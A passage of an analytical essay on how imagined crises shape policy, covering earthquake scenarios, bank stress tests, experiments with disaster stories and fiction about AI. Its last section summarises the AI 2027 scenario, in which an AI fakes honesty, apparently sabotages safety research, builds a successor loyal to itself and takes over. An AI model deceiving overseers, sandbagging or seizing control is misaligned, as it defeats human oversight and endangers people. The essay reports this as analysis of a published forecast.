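After the Hurricane Pam and Cygnus exercises, nobody had a legal duty to repair the faults the players had found, and officials left many of them unrepaired. In at least two fields, though, imagined crises have helped produce binding rules. An imagined earthquake contributed to a Los Angeles law that requires owners to strengthen about 15,000 buildings, and an imagined recession helps determine how much capital the largest banks in the United States must hold.

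### An earthquake at ten in the morning

In 2008 the US Geological Survey (USGS) and its partners completed a detailed scenario of a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in southern California, with contributions from more than 300 people. *The ShakeOut Scenario* (Jones, Bernknopf and colleagues, 2008) set the earthquake at 10 a.m. on 13 November that year, on the southernmost 300 kilometres of the San Andreas Fault. The team chose a likely earthquake rather than the worst possible one. That part of the fault has produced earthquakes of this size about every 150 years, and one stretch last broke more than 300 years ago.

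Geologists assumed that each stretch of the fault would slip by the 2 to 7 metres that had built up since its last earthquake, and added random variation. Four groups then separately modelled how the ground would shake. Engineers entered the modelled shaking into federal software for estimating damage and asked panels of specialists, including water and power operators, what would break and how long repairs would take. Social scientists used those answers to estimate deaths and economic losses.

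The ShakeOut Scenario (2008) estimated that a magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the southern San Andreas Fault would kill about 1,800 people, roughly half of them in fires after the shaking. It also estimated 50,000 injuries that would need emergency care and $213 billion in losses.

| Source of loss | Billions of 2008 dollars |
|---|---|
| Interrupted business | 96.2 |
| Fire | 65.0 |
| Other damage to buildings and contents | 46.2 |
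| Traffic delays and relocation | 4.4 |
| Damage to highways and pipelines | 1.5 |

Broken pipes are a small item in the table, but they would leave some taps dry for six months, and the lack of water would cause about half of the business losses.

These figures have a firmer basis than the forecast in Dark Winter, but the team still had to choose some of them. Engineers could not tell which older steel-framed towers would fall, so the team decided that five would. Jones and colleagues also listed "changing building codes" among the inappropriate uses of their work. They had studied only one of the thousands of earthquakes that could strike the region, which is not enough to tell which precautions are worth their cost.

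### Lucy Jones at city hall

Millions of Californians took part in the first ShakeOut drill that November, and emergency services used the scenario for their own exercise. But Lucy Jones, the USGS seismologist who led the project, complained in Eos' *Los Angeles Gets Serious About Preparing for the Big One* that people used the scenario to plan how to respond to the damage rather than how to prevent it. Five years after the scenario came out, Los Angeles still had no law requiring owners to strengthen the types of building that worried her most.

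In 2013 Jones told the new mayor, Eric Garcetti, that the city had a problem. They agreed that she would stay on the USGS payroll and spend three-quarters of her time in 2014 working for the city. She would explain the consequences of each choice and leave the decisions to Garcetti. She held about 150 meetings with community groups, building associations and city departments.

Garcetti published the resulting plan, *Resilience by Design*, in December 2014. It covered buildings, water and telecommunications, three priorities Jones's team had drawn from ShakeOut. The building proposals concerned "soft-story" apartment blocks and "non-ductile" concrete buildings. Soft-story blocks have a weak ground floor, often parking spaces with flats on thin posts above. Non-ductile buildings, mostly from before 1976, have too little steel reinforcement to bend without breaking. Jones expected the retrofits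 to cost more than a billion dollars.

The city council passed the retrofit law unanimously in October 2015. According to VNNC's *Mayor Garcetti Signs Historic Earthquake Retrofit Measure into Law*, a copy of the mayor's announcement, the law consisted of two of the plan's main recommendations. The link between the simulation and the law is therefore unusually well documented. An owner's duty begins when the city's building department sends an order, according to the National Law Review. The owner must then either prove the building already meets the standard or strengthen it by a deadline.

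### What owners have done so far

Owners of soft-story buildings have seven years to finish the retrofit. The Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety's *Soft Story Retrofit Program Status* (2024) listed 12,347 such buildings at 1 February 2024. The owners of 9,377 of them (76 per cent) had fully complied, and the owners of another 13 per cent had permits but had not finished. The work has cost much more than Jones's minimum. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. hits $1-billion earthquake milestone* (2022) put the cost at $1 billion for the first 8,000 buildings, or about $125,000 each.

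Concrete buildings are harder and more expensive to strengthen, and their owners have 25 years to do it. Nobody seems to know exactly how many have done so. During 2024 the building department gave totals of 73, 91, 127 and finally 101, and reporters found at least four strengthened buildings that the city still listed as unimproved (Los Angeles Times, *Los Angeles’ building earthquake retrofit data have been outdated for years*, 2024). If 101 is about right, owners have dealt with roughly 7 per cent of the about 1,500 older concrete buildings that university researchers counted in the city.

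The city has been slow with its own property too. In 2019 the building department identified 21 city-owned buildings that might fall under the concrete rules. No consultants answered the city's invitation to assess them, so its own engineers did the first checks, finishing by 2023, according to the Los Angeles City Administrative Officer.

### Would Los Angeles have acted anyway?

The Northridge earthquake of January 1994 killed 57 people in and around Los Angeles. About 200 soft-story buildings collapsed, and 16 people died in one of them. Northridge showed which buildings fail, but it cannot explain the timing of a law the council passed 21 years later. It may even have made Californians too confident. ShakeOut was meant partly to correct the belief that a house that survived Northridge would survive anything. The shaking lasted 7 to 15 seconds in 1994, compared with nearly two minutes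 in the ShakeOut scenario.

A newspaper investigation is a more serious rival explanation. On 12 October 2013 the Los Angeles Times published *Many older L.A. buildings could collapse in an earthquake*, which reported that more than 1,000 concrete buildings might be at risk and that the city had rejected calls to list them. Garcetti responded by promising to appoint an earthquake "czar", according to ENR's *Los Angeles Mayor to Tap Quake Czar to Assess Vulnerability*. Three months later researchers gave the city the addresses of about 1,500 concrete buildings and estimated that 5 per cent of them had a high risk of collapse (Purdue University's *Study identifies quake-prone concrete buildings in Los Angeles area*). To persuade Garcetti, Jones also used the example of San Francisco, which had begun to require retrofits without any help from ShakeOut.

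Los Angeles would probably have passed some kind of retrofit law within a few years even without the scenario. In Kingdon's terms, the newspaper opened the policy window, and Jones was the entrepreneur who had had a description of the problem ready for five years. The scenario's influence is hard to separate from that of her reputation, because she had been explaining earthquakes on local television since Northridge. ShakeOut's most distinctive effect was on water supply planning. Los Angeles gets 88 per cent of its water from outside the region, through aqueducts that cross the San Andreas Fault. Jones said nobody in public life had grasped that the aqueducts were certain to break. Garcetti ordered the water department and other suppliers to prepare for the breaks, although the department already had a plan for one of the aqueducts.

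The building law suits the city's general earthquake risk better than the ShakeOut earthquake. Waves from that part of the San Andreas would be large but slow when they reached Los Angeles, and Jones and colleagues expected many smaller old buildings in the city to withstand them. Slow waves are more dangerous to tall buildings, including the steel-framed towers, which the 2015 law does not cover. But a smaller earthquake on a nearer fault, like the Northridge earthquake, would shake low buildings hard. The law also does little directly about fire, which causes half the deaths in the scenario.

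### Oregon's tsunami zone

Publicity about a well-understood danger does not always protect even an existing rule. The Cascadia subduction zone, a fault off the coast of the Pacific Northwest, can produce earthquakes of about magnitude 9 and send a tsunami ashore within minutes. Kathryn Schulz's 2015 *New Yorker* article about such a disaster won a Pulitzer Prize, and in 2016 thousands of officials rehearsed the disaster in an exercise called Cascadia Rising.

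Since 1995 Oregon had barred new schools, hospitals, jails, and police and fire stations from the zone that a tsunami would flood. In June 2019 the legislature repealed the ban. Insurance Journal's *Oregon Lawmakers Repealed Tsunami Zone Building Law* (2019) put the chance of a magnitude 9 earthquake in the coming decades at 30 per cent. The legislators behind the repeal said they had to weigh the danger against an economic disaster that was already happening. David Gomberg, who represented part of the coast, argued that residents would be unable to insure their property without new fire and police stations, and that its value would fall without new schools.

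Lehman (2019) reported in *Tsunami-zone construction bill prompts backlash at seismic advisory panel* that scientists, including the geologist Chris Goldfinger, objected at a July meeting of the state's earthquake commission. The legislature had already voted by then.

Gomberg had a point, since a town with no fire station is also dangerous. The ban barred coastal towns from building in some places but provided no money for land on higher ground. A landlord in Los Angeles could comply with the law by strengthening the ground floor, and a contractor could quote a price for the work. More publicity about the earthquake would not have given the coastal towns a similar option.

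### A recession that sets a number

Bank stress tests began during a real crisis. In February 2009 investors did not know which large American banks would survive, so the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and other regulators estimated how much each of the 19 largest would lose if the recession got worse. In May they published the results and told ten of the banks to raise about $75 billion between them. The Treasury had promised to provide capital to any bank that could not raise it elsewhere, which made the bad results less frightening. Congress made regular tests compulsory in 2010.

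Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and past profits. It absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. Regulators compare it with the bank's assets, weighted by risk.

The Federal Reserve publishes an imaginary recession for each test. In the 2026 version, unemployment rises to 10 per cent and property prices fall sharply (Federal Reserve, 2026). The central bank then uses its own models to estimate how each of the 32 banks would fare, and the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio normally determines its "stress capital buffer".

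A hypothetical bank has risk-weighted assets of $200 billion and capital of $24 billion, a ratio of 12 per cent. In the simulated recession its ratio falls by 5 percentage points to 7 per cent, so it needs a 5-point buffer on top of the 4.5 per cent minimum that applies to every bank. That makes its total requirement 9.5 per cent, or $19 billion, which is meant to let a bank holding exactly that much go through the recession and still have the minimum. This bank has $5 billion more than it needs and could pay some of it to shareholders. If its ratio dropped below 9.5 per cent, the rules would limit its dividends, share buybacks and executive bonuses.

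The real calculation also adds a year's planned dividends, and the largest global banks face a further surcharge. No bank's buffer can be smaller than 2.5 points. Regulators had already agreed on a fixed 2.5-point buffer after the 2008 crisis, so the simulated recession does not change the requirement for a bank at that floor. American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* reported that the banks' combined ratio fell by only 1.8 points in the 2025 test. The tests therefore mostly affect banks with larger losses, and the real crisis better explains the general rise in capital.

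### Why these findings did not lapse

In both Los Angeles and banking, a particular official or board had to decide what to do. Garcetti had promised to deal with the buildings and had Jones working in his office, and the Federal Reserve's board votes on its tests in public. After Exercise Alice, however, nobody was responsible for carrying out the agreed actions.

Somebody other than the government also paid most of the cost of the remedy. Owners pay for retrofits, though they argued with tenants' groups over how to share the bill, and shareholders go without dividends while a bank builds up capital. This made both rules easier to adopt than the expansion of social care that Cygnus called for, which needed public money every year.

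The most important difference was a rule that took effect without a new decision each time. Once an owner in Los Angeles received an order, the deadline applied even if city officials lost interest in earthquakes. A formula converted a bank's test result into a capital requirement. When the British readiness board stopped meeting after Cygnus, it missed no deadline and nobody paid a penalty.

Rules based on simulations are not permanent, as Oregon's legislature showed. People who must pay because of a simulation also have a strong reason to change it.

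### Learning to fit the test

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would revise its stress tests. Bank lobby groups sued it that month, seeking more openness and a say in the tests' design. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, and in October it proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on them.

In February 2026 the board froze banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, so that it could calculate new ones with models the public had reviewed. That summer's test therefore had no effect on capital requirements. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported the smallest fall in the banks' combined capital since 2020. *DFAST 2026*, an analysis by Risk.net, found that 16 banks would have had lower buffers without the freeze.

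The Federal Reserve's board adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one. It will ask for comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. Averaging starts in 2028, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements and leave their overall level about the same.

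Averaging makes the requirement steadier but slower to respond to changes in a bank's risk. If the bank in the example lost 3 points in one test, then took on riskier loans and lost 5 in the next, its requirement would be 8.5 per cent instead of 9.5, or $2 billion less capital, just when it had become more fragile. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reported that Adriana Kugler, a governor who voted for the proposal, worried that requirements would lag the bank accounts they were based on by an average of 18 months.

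The more basic objection is that banks can prepare for a published test without becoming safer. If the models project small losses on one kind of loan and large losses on another that is equally risky, a bank can sell the second and buy the first, reducing its buffer without reducing its risk. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that one Federal Reserve governor accepted that publishing scenarios early could lead banks to adjust their balance sheets.

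Better results do not prove that banks are doing this, because the banks could also have become safer or the test could have become easier. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the final rules, objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) that the board had made model changes that reduced the test's severity and left out others that would have kept it realistic. He had also predicted that public comment would make the tests stagnate, and he saw the freeze as the first example.

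The banks have a reasonable case. A requirement worth billions of dollars should not depend on secret models that banks cannot check for mistakes, and a bank cannot plan sensibly if its requirement jumps every year. But a predictable test is poor at finding weaknesses that nobody has thought of. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and its depositors fled. It had not yet taken part in a stress test, and the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 would have been little help anyway, because interest rates fell in both.

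Some of the people who most want strict tests would therefore stop using the results to set banks' capital requirements. In September 2025 Barr argued for this change and for tailoring the requirements more closely to each bank's condition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants supervisors to use the tests to look for weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and make banks correct the problems. Supervisors could then invent a different disaster each year without having to defend it as a formula. But they would have to decide each time whether to act on what they found, and banks could more easily persuade them not to.

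## Experiments on disaster stories, 2004 to 2026

A film or short story can affect policy only by changing what somebody thinks or wants. The results of a bank stress test, by contrast, go into a formula that sets how much capital the bank must hold, whatever its directors think of the imaginary recession. Surveys in 1983 found that *The Day After* worried its viewers without changing their views on policy, but the publicity around the film made its own effect hard to isolate. Researchers have since studied other disaster stories, and in the best of these studies they randomly assigned what each participant read.

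### Why imagining a disaster might change minds

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who pictured a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who pictured a Ford victory. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game, though they did not predict a better win-loss record. Having some students also explain how the event would come about made no further difference.

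Carroll's explanation was the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman had described a few years earlier in *Availability* (1973). People judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember. But a film can make a rare disaster easy to picture, which can lead people to overestimate its likelihood.

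The effect may extend to behaviour. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, recount an experiment in which homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. But they note that imagining something can also make it seem less likely, and attribute the difference to how easily people can picture it. Readers who struggle to picture an unprecedented disaster may therefore come away from a story about it less worried.

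Stories may also reduce "psychological distance", the sense that an event is far away, will affect other people or may never happen. For example, a story can show floodwater in somebody's kitchen, while an official report might give the number of homes the flood would reach. But most of the evidence suggests that feeling a danger is close often does not lead people to want a law against it.

### *The Day After Tomorrow*

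In the Hollywood film *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, global warming shuts down the Atlantic currents that carry heat north, and violent storms quickly bring on a new ice age. Scientists were debating whether the currents could shut down, but the shutdown they were considering was much slower than the one in the film.

Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, questioned people at a cinema in Norwich, England, as they arrived and again as they left. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. Dividing this rise by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, allows comparison with results from other scales. The standard deviation before the film was 0.91, so concern rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Sixty-one per cent of viewers gave the same answer both times, 26 per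 cent became more concerned and 12 per cent became less concerned.

Viewers also became more worried about radioactive waste and the loss of wildlife, neither of which the film is about. Yet they thought it slightly less likely than before that they would experience climate change in their lifetimes. Carroll's experiments would suggest the opposite. The film made a climate disaster easy to picture, but it may also have made it look like fantasy. A month later, 11 of the viewers met the researchers in small groups. One asked, "How can you freeze the world in a day?", and another admitted that "the feelings fade".

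Straight after the film, 44 per cent of viewers said they would try to do more about climate change. Fewer than 3 per cent planned to join an environmental group or lobby the government, and 15 per cent wanted to help but did not know enough about how. In *Lights, camera... action?*, a study of a later climate film, Howell (2011) describes people's sense that they can do something as one of the most important influences on whether they act. Viewers of *The Day After* had faced the same difficulty.

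American surveys found larger differences between viewers and non-viewers of the film *The Day After Tomorrow*. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), by the climate communication researcher Anthony Leiserowitz, compares national surveys from a week before the film opened and four weeks later. In a later essay, also called *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz reports that 83 per cent of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to think that warming could shut down the Atlantic current or start an ice age, and were more supportive of climate policy.

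Viewers chose to buy a ticket, which makes the film's effect hard to isolate. Leiserowitz adjusted the comparison for demographic and political differences, but two women of the same age, income and party may still differ in how much they care about the climate, and the one who cares more may be more likely to go. The Norwich survey partly avoids this problem because it followed the same people, and only 5 per cent of them said they had come out of interest in climate or environmental films. But it had no comparison group, and about a quarter of the people who started it did not finish. Answering questions about climate change twice in an evening could also have raised some people's concern by itself.

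A June 2004 poll by PIPA, an American polling programme, found that seeing the film had no significant effect on attitudes (*Eight in 10 Americans Support McCain-Lieberman Climate Change Legislation*, 2004). PIPA questioned 753 people, and Leiserowitz estimates that about a tenth of the population saw the film. The poll therefore probably included about 75 viewers, too few to detect a modest difference reliably.

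Only one in ten Americans saw the film, so even if it caused the whole 11-point difference in concern that Leiserowitz found, it would have raised concern across the country by about one point. Public interest was also brief. Leiserowitz and a colleague found that traffic to six websites about global warming was higher from ten days before the film opened until 19 days afterwards.

The satire *Don't Look Up* (2021) may have pushed different viewers in opposite directions. In it, politicians ignore an approaching comet, which the film's makers intended to stand for climate change. *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?* (Marshall and Lu, 2022) reports a survey by Potential Energy, a climate campaign group, that drew more than 2,700 responses. Among people who had watched the film, support for immediate government action was 1 per cent higher for Democrats, 9 per cent higher for independents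 and 15 per cent lower for Republicans. These viewers had also chosen what to watch, so the film may not have caused the differences. But Republicans who chose a climate satire were probably more sympathetic to climate action than other Republicans to begin with, in which case self-selection would not explain their lower support.

### What random assignment adds

When researchers choose by lottery who reads a story, the readers and the comparison group should be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the story probably caused the difference.

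In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (2020), Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to read a short story about climate change or one on another subject. Readers of the climate stories then held slightly stronger beliefs and attitudes about global warming than the comparison group. A month later, the differences were no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain them. Some effect may have remained, but a campaigner could not count on it to last until a vote.

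### Letters from 2050

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested whether a more personal story would work better. They recruited American parents with a child aged 15 or under and showed each parent two versions of 2050, one in which the public had supported a package of climate policies and one in which the public had rejected it.

One group read the two futures as lists of facts. Another read them as AI-generated letters from an unnamed person in 2050. Parents in the remaining group gave their child's name, age, sex and location, and received letters that appeared to come from that child as an adult. In one example, the grown-up child gets married under newly planted trees in the good future, but has to hold the wedding indoors in the bad one because of poor air quality.

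The letters did not increase support for the policies. On a seven-point scale, average support was 5.78 among parents who read the facts, 5.78 among those who read a stranger's letters and 5.73 among those who read their child's. The study was large enough to show that neither kind of letter was likely to have raised support by more than about 0.2 points. But support was already high, which left less room for it to rise.

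The result for donations is less certain. Parents could give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, and 46 per cent of the facts group did so, compared with 50 per cent of the stranger group and 51 per cent of the child group. Chance could explain these differences, but the data are also compatible with an increase of nine or ten percentage points.

Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, by around 0.4 standard deviations. On average, each extra point of empathy went with about half a point more support for the policies. If empathy had caused that support, the stranger's letters should have raised support by about 0.3 points, but they did not raise it at all. Either empathy was not the cause, or the letters also did something that cancelled its effect.

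The letters may have made the good future harder to believe in. Parents who read them rated that future as less likely than parents who read the facts did, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers looked for this difference only after seeing the main results, so it needs to be tested in a new study. If it holds up, a story can make people want a future more even as it makes that future seem less likely to them.

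The study also has an important weakness, because Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures, out of 2,422 who passed their quality checks. The final groups contained 659 parents who read the facts, 515 who read a stranger's letters and 480 who read their child's. If the groups started out equal, about 82 per cent of the parents assigned the facts remained, but only about 60 per cent of those assigned their child's letters. The remaining groups had similar politics and education, but the parents who finished two long letters may have been unusually interested in the subject. That would normally make the letters look more effective than they were, so it probably doesn't explain why the study found no effect on policy support.

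The study also had no comparison group that read nothing about a disaster. Parents in the facts group read about wildfires, power cuts and rising seas in 2050 too. The results therefore show that telling those events as a personal story added nothing to policy support, but they do not show whether describing the events had any effect.

### Writing a disaster into one's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write the story themselves, with help from an AI program. In their first experiment, on science funding, each participant named a health concern and described parts of their daily routine. The program then wrote an opening in which the participant calls a specialist and learns that the next appointment is 14 months away because the hospital has lost a federal grant for training doctors. The participant continued the story for about six minutes.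 Whenever they paused, the program suggested a few words, which they could accept or ignore.

The second experiment used the same design with a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts navigation, card payments and telephones. The first experiment had 1,007 participants and the second had 894, all Americans recruited online.

In both experiments, a comparison group read an expert's story on the same topic. The science funding story was about a girl whom doctors had cured of cancer with a new treatment, and the satellite story was a scenario from a NATO workshop. Comparing these readers with the people who wrote their own stories shows whether a personal story works better than an ordinary one. Another comparison group used the writing program for an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours, to show whether writing with AI affected people's answers whatever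 the subject.

The table gives the difference between people who wrote about the danger and each comparison group, in standard deviations.

| Topic | Comparison group | Feeling that the issue is close | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Read an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Wrote an unrelated story | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Read an expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
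| Satellite security | Wrote an unrelated story | 0.90 | 0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.10 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to above 54 per cent of it, and a rise of 0.67 would move the same person above 75 per cent. On one of the satellite questions, people who had written about the attack rated the issue's personal importance at 83 out of 100, compared with 72 for those who had read the NATO scenario and 69 for those who had written about something else.

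Personal writing made both dangers feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it had a large effect on policy attitudes only for satellites. This is strong evidence that feeling close to a danger and wanting something done about it are separate effects. A campaigner who measured only how close the danger felt would have thought the two experiments equally successful.

### Why satellites and science funding differed

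Ashkinaze and colleagues think the best explanation is that people already had settled views on science funding. They counted nearly thirty times as many stories mentioning science funding as satellite security in American national news outlets over two years. Political ideology also predicted attitudes to science funding better than attitudes to satellite security, as one would expect if people had already taken sides on funding.

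Differences between participants partly support this explanation. Among people who said they knew little about science funding, writing the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story. Among people who said they knew more, it had no effect. But on satellites, the views of even the people more familiar with the topic shifted by about half a standard deviation, so knowledge of a topic cannot explain the whole difference.

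The questions may also explain the difference between the two topics. For science funding, the researchers asked only how much American science had benefited people like the participant over the past decade, and what share of the federal budget should go to the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. A story about a future delay gives people little reason to change their minds about the past decade. The budget question is hard to answer sensibly. The average answers were between 17 and 19 per cent, while the real share is below 1 per cent. For satellites, the researchers used seven questions that were more direct, covering importance, spending and voting. They tested several other explanations, such as changes to the program and people giving the highest possible answers, and found little support for them. Only an experiment that used the same kinds of questions for both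 topics could show whether the questions caused the difference.

The satellite stories may have worked partly by teaching people how they depended on satellites. Around a third of the useful comments on what had worked were about not having realised this, and many of those mentioned having no cash if card payments failed. Players in crisis exercises make similar discoveries about their own plans. People who read the NATO scenario also learned about such effects, but perhaps not about the ones that would disrupt their own day.

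Some participants thought so much about their own troubles that they lost sight of the policy. Others did not believe the story, and one called the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Such complaints were more common about satellites than about science funding, so a story can evidently persuade people on average even when some find it far-fetched.

### From survey answers to laws

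Ashkinaze and colleagues questioned people minutes after they had finished writing, and Powdthavee and colleagues questioned their participants minutes after they had read the letters. Neither team has shown what those people thought a month later. The effects of climate fiction fade, which is a good reason to expect the satellite result to shrink, though people who discover that they carry no cash might remember that longer than they would remember a plot.

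Even a lasting change in opinion may not produce a law. In PIPA's 2004 poll, 81 per cent of Americans supported the emissions targets in a climate bill from Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman. When the pollsters added that the bill would cost the average household about $15 a month, support was still 67 per cent. The Senate had rejected the bill in October 2003, and it rejected a revised version in 2005. It had also rejected a nuclear freeze resolution in 1983, despite public support for a freeze.

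Apart from a reading test on AI experts, researchers have mostly tried disaster stories on the public, whose reactions are also a poor guide to how officials would respond. A minister's specialist advisers know their subject well, so they may resemble the participants whose views on science funding did not change. The minister may be new to the subject and easier to persuade, but will also hear from the treasury, the affected industries and party colleagues before deciding.

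An average can also miss the kind of influence that *WarGames* had. If one reader in 300 asks an official whether the story could happen and the other 299 forget it, an experiment will find almost no effect, even if that one reader is the president. To learn more about officials, researchers could randomly assign members of a legislature to receive either a scenario or a plain briefing with the same facts, then count their questions, amendments and votes over the next year. Even a parliament of several hundred members might be too small to reveal a modest effect, particularly if the members who read the scenario talked to those who had not.

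## Stories and written scenarios about AI, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, forty years after Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order on AI. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Reed as saying that if Biden had not been concerned before the film, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in it.

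Reed said only that the film added to an existing worry, but retellings soon gave the film a larger role. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that it had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order.

The order had many other causes. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Reed was already developing the administration's AI strategy in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was causing alarm about plagiarism and lost jobs. Biden met campaign groups about AI in San Francisco in June, a month before the film opened. His cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. He saw fake images of himself and his dog, and heard software that could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Labour and civil rights groups also pressed the White House to deal with harms AI was already causing.

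The order's contents fit these causes better than they fit the film. It required developers of leading AI systems to share safety test results with the government, which might help against something like the Entity. But it also covered labels for AI-generated content, privacy, discrimination and workers' rights. Reagan had asked his officials whether the plot of *WarGames* could really happen, but no published account has Biden asking a similar question. Biden would almost certainly have signed much the same order without seeing the film.

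In January 2024 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* reported that agencies had completed the tasks due in the order's first 90 days. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### How *AI 2027* was written

Ten weeks later, on 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a much more detailed story that described step by step how AI might surpass people at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

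Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He got many things wrong, but he correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and American export controls on AI chips. He then founded a research group, the AI Futures Project, to write a sequel.

*AI 2027* took more than a year to write. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who wrote most of the first draft, describes the process in an interview with Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to the end. Then they discarded the whole story and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* website. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The team also published separate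 forecasts of computing power, the speed of progress and the goals AI systems might develop.

### One decision and two endings

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to do AI research. By early 2026 its systems have made research on training methods 1.5 times as fast. The figure rises to about 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. Overall progress speeds up less, because about half of it comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A tenfold speed-up in methods makes overall progress about five times as fast.

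In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027. By September the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has goals of its own. OpenBrain trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only on a narrow range of questions, so it learned to appear honest everywhere else. Researchers then find that Agent-4 does some safety work better when they add random noise to it, which suggests but doesn't prove that it was using part of its ability to sabotage the work. An employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down, with a Chinese competitor two months behind.

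In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. AI systems gradually come to run the American and Chinese economies. The two governments agree to put a jointly designed AI in charge, without realising that both sides' systems are pursuing their own goals. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of system and uses its short lead to bring that system under human control. A similar deal with China follows, and humanity survives, though a few people may hold most of the power.

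The authors wrote the race ending first because they found it more plausible. They also tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but Lifland said they could not find realistic politics that would allow the delay. He was less sure about the extinction in the race ending, and told Filan that he put the chance of a hostile AI killing everyone below 50 per cent because keeping people alive would take very few of its resources.

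### What Vance and others did

The scenario got more attention than Lifland had expected. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, recommended it, and Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). About a week later, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario. In *AI #117*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Vance's remarks on AI showed that he was "actually thinking about it for real".

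Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

Vance read *AI 2027* and had the power to act, but his position stayed much the same, and there is no public record that he did anything because of it. In February 2025, before the scenario came out, he had told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The administration's AI plan that July, *Winning the Race*, included some work on understanding and controlling AI systems, but nothing in it can be traced to the scenario.

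Lifland thinks many people outside government started working on AI safety after reading the scenario. This is plausible, but it is one author's impression. The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026. The scenario had made him well known, but by then senators also had real AI incidents to ask about.

### A warning or a reason to race

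Readers can draw opposite policies from *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant it partly as a warning about loss of control. In the race ending, the United States keeps its lead over China, but an AI that neither government controls takes over and everyone dies. A reader who accepts this should want both countries to slow down.

But someone who wants to race can also find plenty of support in the same story. China steals the most valuable technology in the world, and the American government responds with tighter security and stricter controls on chip exports. In the slowdown ending, people survive because OpenBrain has a few months to spare. A reader could reasonably conclude that the United States needs a bigger lead so that it has time to be careful at the end. Vance's answer about a pause starts from the same worry about China.

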